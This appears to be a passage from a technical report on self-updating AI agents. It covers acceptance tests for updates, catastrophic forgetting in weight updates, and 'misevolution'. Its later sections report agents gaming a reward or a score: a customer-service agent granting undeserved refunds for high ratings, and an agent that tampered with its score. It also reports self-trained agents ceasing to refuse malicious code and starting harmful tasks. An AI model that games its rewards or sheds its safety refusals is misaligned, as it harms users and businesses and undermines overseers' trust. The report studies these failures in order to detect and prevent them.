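Changes to code can conflict in the same way. In one of Shah and Kathrotia's examples, an agent gains a filter that shortens the output of its tools and a check that reads error messages. Each works alone, but together they fail because the filter removes the message the check needs to read. Wei and colleagues therefore call for testing the combination that will run, including any merged edits.

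### Weighing losses against gains

A rule against breaking any working task can block an update that fixes ten tasks and breaks one. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues allow an update to break tasks as long as its gains outweigh the losses. They aim to raise the agent's average score over all the tasks users bring.

They divide the tasks into those the agent now fails and those it gets right, which they call retained tasks. If it succeeds at a task three times out of four, the task counts as three-quarters retained and one-quarter failed. Let Z be the share of failures and L the amount that an update's effect on failed tasks adds to the overall average. Let δ be the largest average change permitted on retained tasks. Then

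change in overall average ≥ L − (1 − Z) × δ.

An update is certain to help if L is greater than (1 − Z) × δ. This condition is conservative because δ limits changes in both directions, but the formula counts every change as a loss.

With 30% failures and a permitted average change of 0.05, the most the agent could lose on retained tasks is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 of the overall average. To outweigh that loss, the fix must improve the failed tasks by more than 0.035 / 0.3, or about 0.12, on average. For an agent that fails 30 of 100 equally common tasks, fixing four would be enough.

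Suppose an update to this agent fixes ten tasks and breaks two. The average change on retained tasks is 2/70, or about 0.03, and the gain is 0.10, so the update meets the condition. The replay test would reject the update if it replayed one of the broken tasks, but with only two protected cases drawn at random from the 70, the chance of that is about 6%.

A worse update might fix three tasks and break ten. It fails Cai and colleagues' condition because the average change on retained tasks is 0.14. The replay test would probably miss the damage. It vetoes an update for any loss it finds, but two random protected cases would include a broken task only 27% of the time.

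In practice, nobody knows an update's true effects, so Cai and colleagues add margins for sampling error. They call the resulting check Two-Gate validation, though it is unrelated to the safeguard of the same name that caps an agent's capacity. Suppose the estimates could be off by 0.02 for the gain, 0.03 for the average change and 0.05 for the failure rate. The measured gain would then have to exceed 0.02 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.08, more than twice the original requirement. These margins are one reason only two of the 288 candidates in their experiment passed.

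The condition also allows losses to be concentrated in a small group of tasks. If a group makes up a share w of the retained tasks, its average change can be as large as δ/w. With δ at 0.05, a group that makes up 5% of the retained tasks could go from complete success to complete failure. For example, a customer-service agent could improve at everything else but stop handling cancellations correctly.

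Cai and colleagues offer a stricter version that limits the average change among the worst-affected tasks. For example, a limit of 0.05 on the worst-affected tenth also holds for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the retained tasks. Checking this limit can take up to about ten times as many test tasks.

Weighing a fix's gains against its losses makes sense for ordinary performance, where completed tasks are worth roughly the same. A veto is better when a fix breaks behaviour that no gain can justify losing, such as asking for confirmation before a payment.

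### A ceiling set by the test

As an agent improves, it has fewer failures left to fix. Eventually, even a perfect fix cannot offset the losses that Cai and colleagues' rule allows for.

Consider an agent that either succeeds or fails at each task and now fails 4% of them. Fixing every failure would add 0.04 to the average. With a permitted change of 0.05 on the other 96%, the rule demands a gain of more than 0.048, so no update can pass. The agent gets stuck at a success rate of about 95.2%. In general, the rule can approve an update only while the current average score is below

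1 − (1 − Z) × δ − (allowance for sampling error).

If the allowance is 0.05, this agent gets stuck at about 90.5%.

The ceiling comes from the test, not the agent, because the rule subtracts the full permitted change for every candidate, even one that breaks nothing. Cai and colleagues' alternative, the Measured-margin rule, subtracts only the losses measured in testing, plus an allowance for error. An update that fixed half of the remaining failures and broke nothing would add 0.02, and this rule could approve it if the tests were precise enough.

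Measuring precisely takes many more runs near a perfect score. In a test design that Cai and colleagues prove sufficient, halving the remaining gap takes about four times as many tasks and four times as many runs on each task, or about 16 times as many runs in all. The minimum they prove necessary only doubles when the gap halves, so other designs may need fewer runs.

### Decline within the margin

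Small permitted losses can still add up if the acceptance rule compares each candidate only with the version before it. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It can occur when they test each new drug only to show that it is not much worse than an existing one.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same problem in medical software that learns from new data. Until 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. That year it proposed letting a company agree a procedure for future changes in advance and then follow it without further review. Feng and colleagues consider an update acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no more than a fixed margin worse on any other. Like the designers of the Self-Healing Harness,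 they do not assume that the proposed changes are good.

Suppose the margin is 0.05, and each of ten updates is slightly better than its predecessor on one measure but 0.04 worse on another. If the tests measure these differences accurately, all ten updates pass, and together they lose 0.40 on the second measure.

ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans, detected 87% of them in the evaluation before its approval. Ten updates that each lowered that rate by four percentage points would reduce it to 47%. Each update could still count as an improvement if it raised slightly fewer false alarms.

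Cai and colleagues' condition requires every update to raise the overall average, so the average can't decline in this way. A series of updates could still make the agent steadily worse at the same small group of tasks.

The remedy is to compare every candidate with a fixed baseline, such as the first approved version. In the example, the first update would pass with a loss of 0.04, but the second would fail because it would be 0.08 below the baseline. The total loss stays within 0.05 however many updates follow, unless a test gives the wrong result. Lonkar's fixed reference version works this way, and Shah and Kathrotia also define their acceptance test against the starting harness.

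A developer could instead use a smaller margin, letting each update lose at most 0.005 to keep the total loss within 0.05 over ten updates. But a test needs about 100 times as many tasks to measure a difference a tenth as large, so testing against a fixed baseline takes far fewer tasks.

A fixed baseline does not protect later gains. If an agent's score rises from a baseline of 0.70 to 0.90, it could later fall to 0.65 and still be within the allowed margin. Developers can avoid this by raising the baseline after a well-established gain, as long as they never lower it again.

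Feng and colleagues point out that two simple policies, comparing an update with the current version or with the first one, do not control errors over a whole series of tests. In their simulations, decline was common under policies without such control. Two other policies, which cap the expected number or share of bad approvals, limited the decline and still approved most of the useful updates.

The limits on error for those two policies hold only if the patients and the source of the data stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses the case where the data change over time.

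The Self-Healing Harness always compares a replay of a saved session with that session's original score, which serves as a fixed baseline. If two rules each lower the score on the same session by 0.04, the re-test would report a loss of 0.08. But if a session is saved later in the run, its baseline comes from an agent that has already changed, so it includes any earlier losses. To prevent this, a developer would have to save a broad range of sessions, including fully successful ones, before the agent writes its first rule.

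## SEAL: forgetting when a model trains on its own updates

The Self-Healing Harness stores what an agent learns as text, without changing the model's weights. An agent can instead train its model on what it has learned, so that it doesn't have to read a growing list of rules. But training a neural network on new material can damage its earlier abilities, even unrelated ones. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it is the main weakness of SEAL, a 2025 system in which a language model writes its own training data.

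### Why new training damages old abilities

To train a network, a program compares the network's output on an example with the right answer, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The network uses the same weights for its other tasks, but the error on the new example doesn't measure performance on those tasks. According to *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), a network trained on one task and then another loses the first because the later training changes the weights that the first task depends on.

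Forgetting can happen in a model with only two weights. Suppose a model takes two inputs, x and y, and outputs ax + by, where the weights a and b are both 1. For the input (1, 1), it correctly outputs 2. It now has to learn to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Training raises a to 3 and leaves b unchanged, because b has no effect when y is 0. The model now gives the right output for (1, 0), but it outputs 4 instead of 2 for (1, 1).

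The model could get both answers right with a = 3 and b = −1. Training doesn't reach this solution because the new example produces no update to b.

A text rule is much easier to undo than a weight update. If a developer deletes a rule, the next session runs as if it had never existed, apart from any notes or tools that the agent built on it. A developer could subtract the third of ten weight updates, but the later seven build on weights that included it, so the result would be a model nobody has tested. Restoring a copy saved before the third update removes its effects completely, but also discards the later seven.

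### How SEAL trains itself

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, wanted a model to absorb new information by rewriting it, as a student rewrites lecture notes. In their main experiment, the model Qwen2.5-7B learned passages from SQuAD, a collection of short texts with questions and answers. Each update took four steps:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, such as restatements and conclusions. This list is the "self-edit".
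2. A program trains the model on the passage and the list. It uses LoRA, a method that keeps the existing weights fixed during training and learns a small correction to add to them.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The share of right answers becomes the reward for the self-edit.

An outer loop uses these rewards to teach the model to write better self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five self-edits, and the loop tests each one in three trial updates and keeps the best of the five. It then trains the model to write more like the 50 it kept. One round requires 750 trial updates and takes about six hours on two high-end processors. SEAL went through two rounds.

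Zweiger and colleagues then tested the model on 200 other passages with 974 questions. In one test, a fresh copy of the model learned each passage separately. In the other, a single model learned all 200 together.

| Training material | One passage at a time | All 200 together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
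| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, so the rewriting matters. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 in the first test is about seven questions, too few to show that its data are better. Its lead with 200 passages is more convincing.

In a smaller experiment with visual puzzles, the model chose its own training settings instead of writing text. After reward training, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, up from 20%. But the test had only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had selected because a model of this size could solve them with suitable settings.

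SEAL's reward depends only on performance on the new task, so a self-edit that taught the model a passage perfectly but ruined its arithmetic would still receive the full reward. Computing the reward also requires questions with known answers, which an agent reading a new document in deployment usually doesn't have.

### Re-testing after every update

If a fresh copy of the model learns each passage, it has no earlier updates to forget, so Zweiger and colleagues ran a separate experiment to measure forgetting. One model learned a series of passages through eight successive updates. After each update, they re-tested it on every passage it had learned so far.

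Scores on earlier passages gradually declined as updates accumulated, though the model did not collapse. SEAL had no protection against forgetting, and this experiment was meant as a baseline for later work. Each score had a standard error of about two to four points, so the overall decline is more certain than the difference between any two neighbouring scores.

Eight updates are very few for an agent that learns every day. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied SEAL's method to 100 passages in a row. The model then answered 1.3% of the questions on earlier passages correctly, compared with 28.2% for a model that had learned none of the passages. They used a different variant of Qwen2.5-7B and different training settings, so this was not an exact replication, but it suggests that the slow decline over eight updates can become a collapse with more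 updates.

### Measuring what a model has forgotten

Researchers usually record forgetting in a table with one row per update and one column per task. This invented example uses three passages, and each number is the percentage of correct answers.

| | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any update | 30 | 34 | 32 |
| After learning passage 1 | 50 | | |
| After learning passage 2 | 44 | 52 | |
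| After learning passage 3 | 38 | 47 | 48 |

The scores along the diagonal (50, 52 and 48) show how well the model learned each passage at the time. The last row shows what it still knows. If A(i, j) is the score on task j after update i, the average forgetting after N updates is

[1 / (N − 1)] × Σ [A(j, j) − A(N, j)], summed over the earlier tasks j = 1 to N − 1.

In the example, passage 1 has lost 12 points and passage 2 has lost 5, so average forgetting is 8.5 points. Passage 1 is still 8 points above its score of 30 from before any update, so the model has kept some of what it learned. A score below 30 would mean that the updates had also damaged what the model knew beforehand.

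Average forgetting can make a model that learned very little look good. In the 100-passage experiment, the model trained with SEAL's method scored an average of 13.7% just after learning each passage and later lost about 12 points. Wang and colleagues' method, SCoL, fell from 35.4% to 20.5%, a loss of about 15 points. SCoL therefore has worse average forgetting, even though it clearly produced the better model.

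Accuracy also hides losses within a single task, because newly right answers cancel out newly wrong ones. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counts the two separately. Suppose a model answers the same 500 questions before and after an update:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right before | 255 | 45 | 300 |
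| Wrong before | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 305 | 195 | 500 |

The score rises from 300 to 305 because the model gains 50 correct answers and loses 45. Accuracy goes up by one percentage point, even though the model now gets wrong 15% of the questions it used to answer correctly. If the 45 lost answers all concerned a shop's refund policy, customers would notice them much more than you would expect from the average.

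This happens with real models. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. On average, 3.56% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points. Across the 2,048 test questions, that is about 73 correct answers lost and 74 gained.

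Some of these changes may only reflect different guesses. If a model guesses at random on 100 four-option questions, it will get about 25 right. If it guesses again at random after an update, about 19 right answers will become wrong and about 19 wrong answers will become right. Harmon developed versions of the counts that correct for chance, but Cho and colleagues reported the raw counts.

### What the main safeguards guarantee

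Four methods of preventing forgetting give the following results in the two-weight model. The last column is for an input not used in training or testing, for which the model originally output 1.

| Method | a | b | New input (1, 0), should be 3 | Old input (1, 1), should be 2 | Untested input (0, 1), was 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safeguard | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Replay | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
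| Elastic weight consolidation | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Orthogonal gradient updates | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Frozen model, adapter on | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Frozen model, adapter off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

**Replay** mixes old examples into the new training data, so that the model is also trained to keep the old answers right. These examples help make the change, whereas the Self-Healing Harness replays old sessions only to test one. Replay doesn't guarantee in advance that the model will keep its old abilities. Developers can check afterwards that it still gets the replayed examples right, but this doesn't prove that it gets others right. Replay also requires the old data, and few people who adapt a language model have its original training data.

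**Elastic weight consolidation (EWC)** makes it costly to change weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Training minimises

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ F_i × (θ_i − θ*_i)².

L_new is the error on the new task, θ_i is a weight and θ*_i is its value after training on the old task. F_i is an estimate of how important that weight was to the old task, based on how much the old task's error changes when the weight changes. A larger λ protects the old task more but makes the new one harder to learn.

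In the table, λ and both importances are 1. EWC sets a to 2, a compromise that leaves both answers off by one. It doesn't find the solution that gets both right because its penalty considers each weight separately, so it can't account for how lowering b would make up for raising a.

EWC discourages forgetting but doesn't limit how much can occur. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found that it greatly reduced forgetting on two sets of altered handwritten digits but made new tasks slightly harder to learn. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) calls the method promising but says that questions about its theoretical basis and wider use remain open. EWC also requires two extra numbers per weight, or 14 billion for a model with 7 billion weights, and Wang and colleagues note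 that reliable estimates of importance take a lot of computation for models this large.

**Orthogonal gradient updates** avoid any direction of change that would affect the old answers. For a small change Δ in the weights w, the output f on an old input x becomes approximately

f(x; w + Δ) ≈ f(x; w) + ∇f(x; w) · Δ.

The gradient ∇f shows how the output responds to each weight. If Δ is at right angles to it, the last term is zero and the output stays the same. For the old input (1, 1), the gradient is also (1, 1), so any increase in a requires an equal decrease in b. Training then reaches a = 3 and b = −1.

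Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved a no-forgetting result for this method in the neural tangent kernel regime. In this idealised setting, the gradients stay the same throughout training, as they do in the two-weight model, so the approximation above is exact. In an ordinary network, the gradients change as the weights do, so the stored gradients go out of date and small errors accumulate. Bennani and colleagues also describe this change as an important practical limit.

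Sengupta points out that the result also requires unbounded memory. The method has to store a gradient for every old output it protects, and each gradient contains one number per weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes per number, one gradient takes up 14 gigabytes and a thousand take up 14 terabytes. Each stored gradient can also rule out another direction of change. In the two-weight model, a second old example could leave no direction for learning anything new.

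**A frozen model with removable adapters** keeps the original weights and stores each update as a separate correction. With the adapter off, the model behaves exactly as it did before the update, even on untested inputs. This is the strongest guarantee of the four, but it doesn't apply while the adapter is on, so a person or program has to decide which requests need the adapter. If several adapters are on at once, their corrections add up and can interfere with each other, just as changes to shared weights can.

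Two simpler methods have had mixed results. Harmon found that merging the weights of several models into one did not reliably reduce forgetting. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, had more success with freezing only the lowest layers, those closest to the input. In their test, this raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, while methods based on penalties, generated replay, merging and gradients reached at most 22%.

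### Replaying what the model already knows

A language model can generate text that resembles its training data, so it can produce its own examples for replay. Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that this nearly eliminated forgetting when the model had spare capacity. But they found that replay could not prevent forgetting in models that had already learned close to as much as they could hold, because those models had to overwrite old knowledge to learn anything new.

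Cho and colleagues studied whether self-generated replay also protects abilities that the replayed material does not cover. Before each update, a frozen copy of the model wrote questions and answers for four known tasks, including school maths and general knowledge, and the researchers mixed these with the new training data. They tested the updated model on four tasks that they had not used to produce the replay.

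In one experiment, the 4-billion-parameter model learned to classify the stance that a text takes. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Training data | Change in accuracy on the four other tasks (points) |
| --- | --- |
| New task only | −4.34 |
| New task and replay of one old task | −3.99 |
| New task and stored examples of four old tasks | +0.86 |
| New task and self-generated examples of four old tasks | +1.07 |

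All four versions improved by almost 28 points on the new task. Replaying one task did little to protect the others, but replaying four different tasks protected them well. The model's own examples worked about as well as real ones, which is useful when the old data are unavailable.

A rise in average accuracy can hide losses, so Cho and colleagues also measured how many previously correct answers stayed correct. After training on medical questions with replay of all four tasks, the three models, from smallest to largest, kept 88.7%, 93.3% and 96.0% of those answers on the other tasks. With replay of only two tasks, they kept about three to four percentage points less.

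Even 96% could be too low for an agent that updates often. If each update permanently removed 4% of the remaining right answers, 44% would be left after twenty updates. Real losses may not compound this way, because a later update can restore an answer. But Cho and colleagues' main experiments use a single update, and they tested two consecutive updates only once, with mixed results.

Replay can also reduce gains on the new task when it replaces new examples. The experiments above added replay examples to the new ones. When Cho and colleagues instead kept the total at 256 examples and used 59 of them for replay, the average loss on the worst-affected task shrank from 1.56 to 0.68 points, but the gain in medical accuracy also fell, from 1.17 to 0.49 points. These figures are rough because each method had only two runs. Some of the protection may also have come from training less on the new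 task.

Forgetting also depends on the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. In a separate test without replay, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained at the lowest rate gained 12 points on the stance task and kept 97% of the answers it had previously got right on other tasks. At a rate 100 times higher, it kept only 33% and got worse at the stance task as well. An agent that chooses its own training settings, as SEAL did for the puzzles, could therefore do serious damage by setting the learning rate too high.

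### Twenty facts, one at a time

Cho and colleagues' replay protects a model's existing knowledge during an update. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) examines whether facts learned in one update survive the next. The researchers taught Qwen3 models twenty invented facts in sequence, making each update part of the weights before starting the next. One of the facts was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C.

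The researchers compared two kinds of training data. One repeated the same statement in two fixed formats, and the other used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and practical consequences. After training on the twentieth fact, the 4-billion-parameter model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. With a second set of facts, the results were 3% and 37%.

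In a further experiment, O'Neill and colleagues separated the effect of how the model learned a fact from the effect of how it learned the next ten. They tried all four combinations with 24 facts and three runs of each.

| How the model learned the original fact | Next ten facts from repeated statements | Next ten facts from varied examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
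| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the model learned the original fact made no clear difference to its later accuracy on that fact. Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the original one by about 38 points (95% confidence interval 29 to 46). Even if thorough tests show that an update taught the model a fact, a developer can't tell how long the model will retain it, because that depends on later training.

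The reason varied examples helped is less certain. Repeated statements also changed the weights more, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that varied examples may have helped partly by making the updates smaller.

They also tried a method related to orthogonal gradient updates. It kept all the earlier adapters frozen and active, and encouraged each new one to respond to different directions in the model's internal signals. The overlap between adapters fell by more than half, but accuracy on the harder questions was 46.7% with the method and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to count as an improvement across three runs. Freezing earlier adapters doesn't preserve their effects if later ones add to the same output.

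After twenty updates with varied examples, the model's score on 100 questions and formatting tasks unrelated to the invented facts also fell, from 81.0% to 62.3%. Its accuracy in using new facts that researchers put in its prompt fell from 83.3% to 73.9%. For facts like these, a text note would have been more reliable and easier to remove.

Some forgotten knowledge may still be in the weights. Training on repeated statements of a fact raised the probability the model gave to that statement. In 54 cases, the model later failed every question about the fact but typically kept 69% of that increase. Most of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. These results suggest that newer facts interfered with older ones, but they don't prove that the old answers can be recovered.

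Zheng and colleagues have stronger evidence of recovery. They trained a small model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. When it started learning about 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. They then retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to at least 96%, which would have been impossible if the model had lost the facts.

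A developer may therefore need only a few old examples to restore a whole ability, but users still get wrong answers until somebody notices the problem and fixes it.

### Choosing which layers to change

SEAL learns what to train on, whereas SCoL, a system by Wang and colleagues, learns which layers of the network to update. Given a passage, SCoL selects up to ten of the model's 28 layers, and a program then trains only those.

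During SCoL's own training, the model proposes ten selections for each passage, and the program tries them all. Each selection's reward is the accuracy on the new passage minus the average forgetting from the formula above, which is the average drop on earlier passages from their scores just after the model learned each one. The program keeps the best candidate and teaches the model to prefer selections that earned higher rewards.

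In the test, the model learned 100 passages in sequence and chose its layers only once for each.

| Method | Accuracy just after learning each passage | Accuracy on earlier passages at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL's method in sequence | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |
| SCoL without the forgetting penalty | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL | 35.4% | 20.5% |

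The penalty for forgetting added nearly six points to the final score. Choosing the layers separately for each passage helped the model learn but made little difference to what it remembered. Always training the last ten layers gave a final score 0.4 points lower, a gap well within SCoL's standard error of 1.3.

However, every sequential method left the model scoring lower on the earlier passages than it did with no updates. Forgetting between updates is not the only cause, because a model that Wang and colleagues trained on all 100 passages together scored 26.5%, also below the model with no updates. Training on 200 passages together produced a clear gain in SEAL's original experiments, so the poor results may partly reflect the settings in this comparison.

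SCoL did better when it absorbed long documents in pieces and then answered a question about each one. It scored 42.3% on 40 shorter documents and 37.0% on 20 longer ones, compared with 32.5% and 29.5% for the model without the documents. These tests measure whether the model retained each document but don't measure whether it kept its other abilities.

SCoL does not guarantee that the model won't forget. The penalty influences the model's choices during training, but once the system is in use, nothing re-tests the old passages or rejects a harmful update. An acceptance rule could add that check, but only for passages with saved questions.

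### Abilities nobody tested

None of these methods bounds how much an active weight update can damage an untested ability, and protecting the known examples can shift the damage to others. With either replay or orthogonal updates, the two-weight model gets the old and new answers right, but its output for the untested input (0, 1) changes from 1 to −1. With no safeguard, that output would have stayed at 1.

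Cho and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, because replaying four tasks also protected four others. But all eight were standard tests of knowledge, reasoning or reading, so the results don't establish that replaying such tasks would preserve a very different behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

A test on a random sample of requests can bound the average drop in performance, but a rare ability could still disappear almost unnoticed. If only one request in 10,000 needs that ability, losing it lowers the average score by at most 0.01 percentage points.

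Learning theory also offers bounds on forgetting, but Sengupta notes that they rely on a reference point chosen independently of the data. An agent breaks this condition if it keeps using its latest version as the reference while generating its own training data.

A developer who needs to preserve everything the model could do before an update has to keep the old weights and use them for some requests. The developer also has to work out which requests should go to the old model.

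## Misevolution: updates that improve the agent and weaken its safety

An agent's ordinary work rarely tests whether it will refuse a harmful request or notice a scam, so it can lose these abilities while its scores go up. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of misevolution, which can happen without an attacker, in updates to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of model calls it runs for each task).

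For everything except tools, they compared self-evolving systems before and after the updates.

| What changed | System and what it learned from | Safety measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Absolute-Zero (7B coding model), self-made coding puzzles | Refuses to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | SEAgent, self-chosen computer tasks | Completes unsafe actions | 39.5% | 55.3% |
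| Memory | SE-Agent, software repairs | Refuses to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow, short programming exercises | Refuses to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The refusal rates come from RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious programs. The SEAgent figures come from RiOSWorld, a safety test for agents that operate a computer through its screen.

### Training that wears away refusals

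In Absolute-Zero, a single model writes coding puzzles, solves them and trains on the results, while a program checks the answers by running the code. Shao and colleagues tested four versions, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, on three sets of harmful requests. All twelve safety scores fell, by 2.7 to 11.6 percentage points. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the model every ten, safety declined gradually.

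The likely cause is forgetting, as in SEAL. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is especially easy to erode because developers add it late and it changes the model only superficially. Ordinary retraining can have the same effect, but a developer who prepares the data can include examples of safe behaviour. That is harder when the agent generates its own data.

SEAgent chooses its own practice tasks and makes them harder as it improves. Before this training, it refused to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, but afterwards it opened an image editor and began the job. Its rate of unsafe completions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% in tasks involving phishing websites, although it fell from 44.4% to 12.5% in tasks involving CAPTCHAs.

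The rates for individual categories are rough because the researchers used only 140 cases across ten categories. Some pairs of rates, such as 60.0% and 91.7% for multimedia tasks, can't come from the same small number of cases, so the researchers apparently scored different numbers of cases before and after. The overall rise of about 16 points is still larger than chance would usually produce in a test of this size.

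### Memories that teach harmful shortcuts

SE-Agent (unrelated to SEAgent) learns without changing its weights. It worked on 50 software problems for three rounds and condensed what it had learned into written strategies. The agent refused 159 of 160 requests for malicious code before these strategies were added to its input, and 87 afterward. The share of requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

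Experience from harmless tasks can weaken safety in web-browsing and embodied agents too. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, attribute this to the experience's focus on carrying out tasks. Notes on how to finish a job give an agent many examples of acting and few, if any, of rightly declining to act.

An agent can also learn a specific bad habit from its memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the ratings they had earned. In one medical case, reassurance and breathing exercises had worked well before, and the agent recommended them to a user who had been shot. Across the cases, models acted unsafely 71.8% of the time on average with these records and never without them.

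The researchers wrote these records by hand, so the result measures how readily a model follows a misleading record, not how often an agent creates one. A simulation of 100 rounds of customer service gives some evidence that agents do create misleading records. The agent behaved steadily until its safety collapsed at round 60, so a safety test at round 50 would not have predicted the collapse. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

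### Tools reused in the wrong place

An agent may build a tool for one job and then reuse it where it isn't suitable. In one example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the tool on medical data, but the tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks, in which the agent could build a tool during the first task and reuse it in a second, more security-sensitive one. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, 34.5% because the tool itself was flawed and 31.0% because the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. There was no comparison with agents that write a new tool for each task, so it is unclear how much of this risk comes from reuse and how much from the models' general tendency to write insecure code.

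In a separate experiment, researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight public software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most careful model refused only 7.28% of the samples. This risk requires an attacker, so it is not misevolution in the narrow sense. The instructions also told the models to rely mainly on each project's description instead of its code, which must have made the malicious code easier to miss.

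### A workflow that filters out refusals

AFlow searches for the arrangement of model calls that scores best on a set of tasks. After 20 rounds on programming exercises, it had replaced a single attempt with three independent attempts and a final step that picks one. The final step tended to prefer more detailed solutions, a risk that isn't obvious from the design. When one attempt only imitated a harmful function and another implemented it, the final step chose the working version.

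Suppose a workflow makes three independent attempts at a request, each attempt ends in a refusal 36.3% of the time, and the final step selects any program over a refusal. The workflow then refuses only when all three attempts do, which happens 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time. Shao and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are not independent in practice, so the close match may be partly luck.

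### How much the remedies recovered

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for each route.

| Remedy | Measure | Before updates | After updates | With remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra safety training (Absolute-Zero, 7B base model) | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Telling the agent that memories are only for reference (SE-Agent) | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
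| The same instruction (hand-written records) | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Safety instruction for the final step (AFlow) | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Extra training recovered almost three-quarters of a small loss, while the instructions recovered only about a quarter of much larger ones. For outside tools, explicitly telling one model to check whether a project was safe raised its refusals of malicious projects from 7.28% to 69.0%, though it still accepted almost a third. The model could evidently recognise many of the threats but had not been checking for them.

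The researchers recommend an automatic security scan before an agent saves a tool it has built and another safety check whenever it reuses the tool. They did not test this proposal.

### Why performance tests miss the loss

AFlow chose its workflow by its score on programming exercises, and SE-Agent drew its strategies from software repairs. Neither set of tasks is designed to include requests that an agent should refuse, so an agent's score doesn't suffer if it always complies. An acceptance rule such as PACE could therefore approve an update that makes the agent stop refusing, based on very strong evidence that the update improves the score.

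Sometimes harmful behavior raises the agent's score. In the refund simulation, customers gave higher ratings when they got money they weren't entitled to. Unlike one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, which tampered with its score, this agent earned its score, but in a way that hurt the business. More tests of customer satisfaction would have made the update look even better.

### Safety tests as protected cases

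Developers can add harmful requests and risky situations to the protected cases that an agent must pass after every update. This works well for detecting large drops in safety. SE-Agent went from refusing nearly every request for malicious code to refusing 54.4%, so testing it on five randomly chosen requests would have revealed the problem about 95% of the time.

Smaller losses are much harder to detect. For the smallest Absolute-Zero model, the share of safe responses on one test fell from 64.0% to 59.5%. If each version answered a separate random sample of requests, a tester would need about 1,400 requests per version for an 80% chance of detecting this drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Running both versions on the same requests would reduce the number needed.

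The rarer a harm is, the more trials it takes to detect. If an agent completes 3,000 independent trials without causing harm, one can be 95% confident that it causes harm less than about once in 1,000 tasks. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day could still cause harm about ten times a day. Lowering the limit to once in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 trials without harm. These results apply only to the version tested.

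The trials also have to cover the relevant hazards. A thousand requests for malicious code would not reveal that a customer-service agent has started giving away refunds, or that a medical agent no longer recognises an emergency. An acceptance rule that treats safety tests as protected cases can limit losses on the hazards those tests cover, but it provides no assurance about other hazards.

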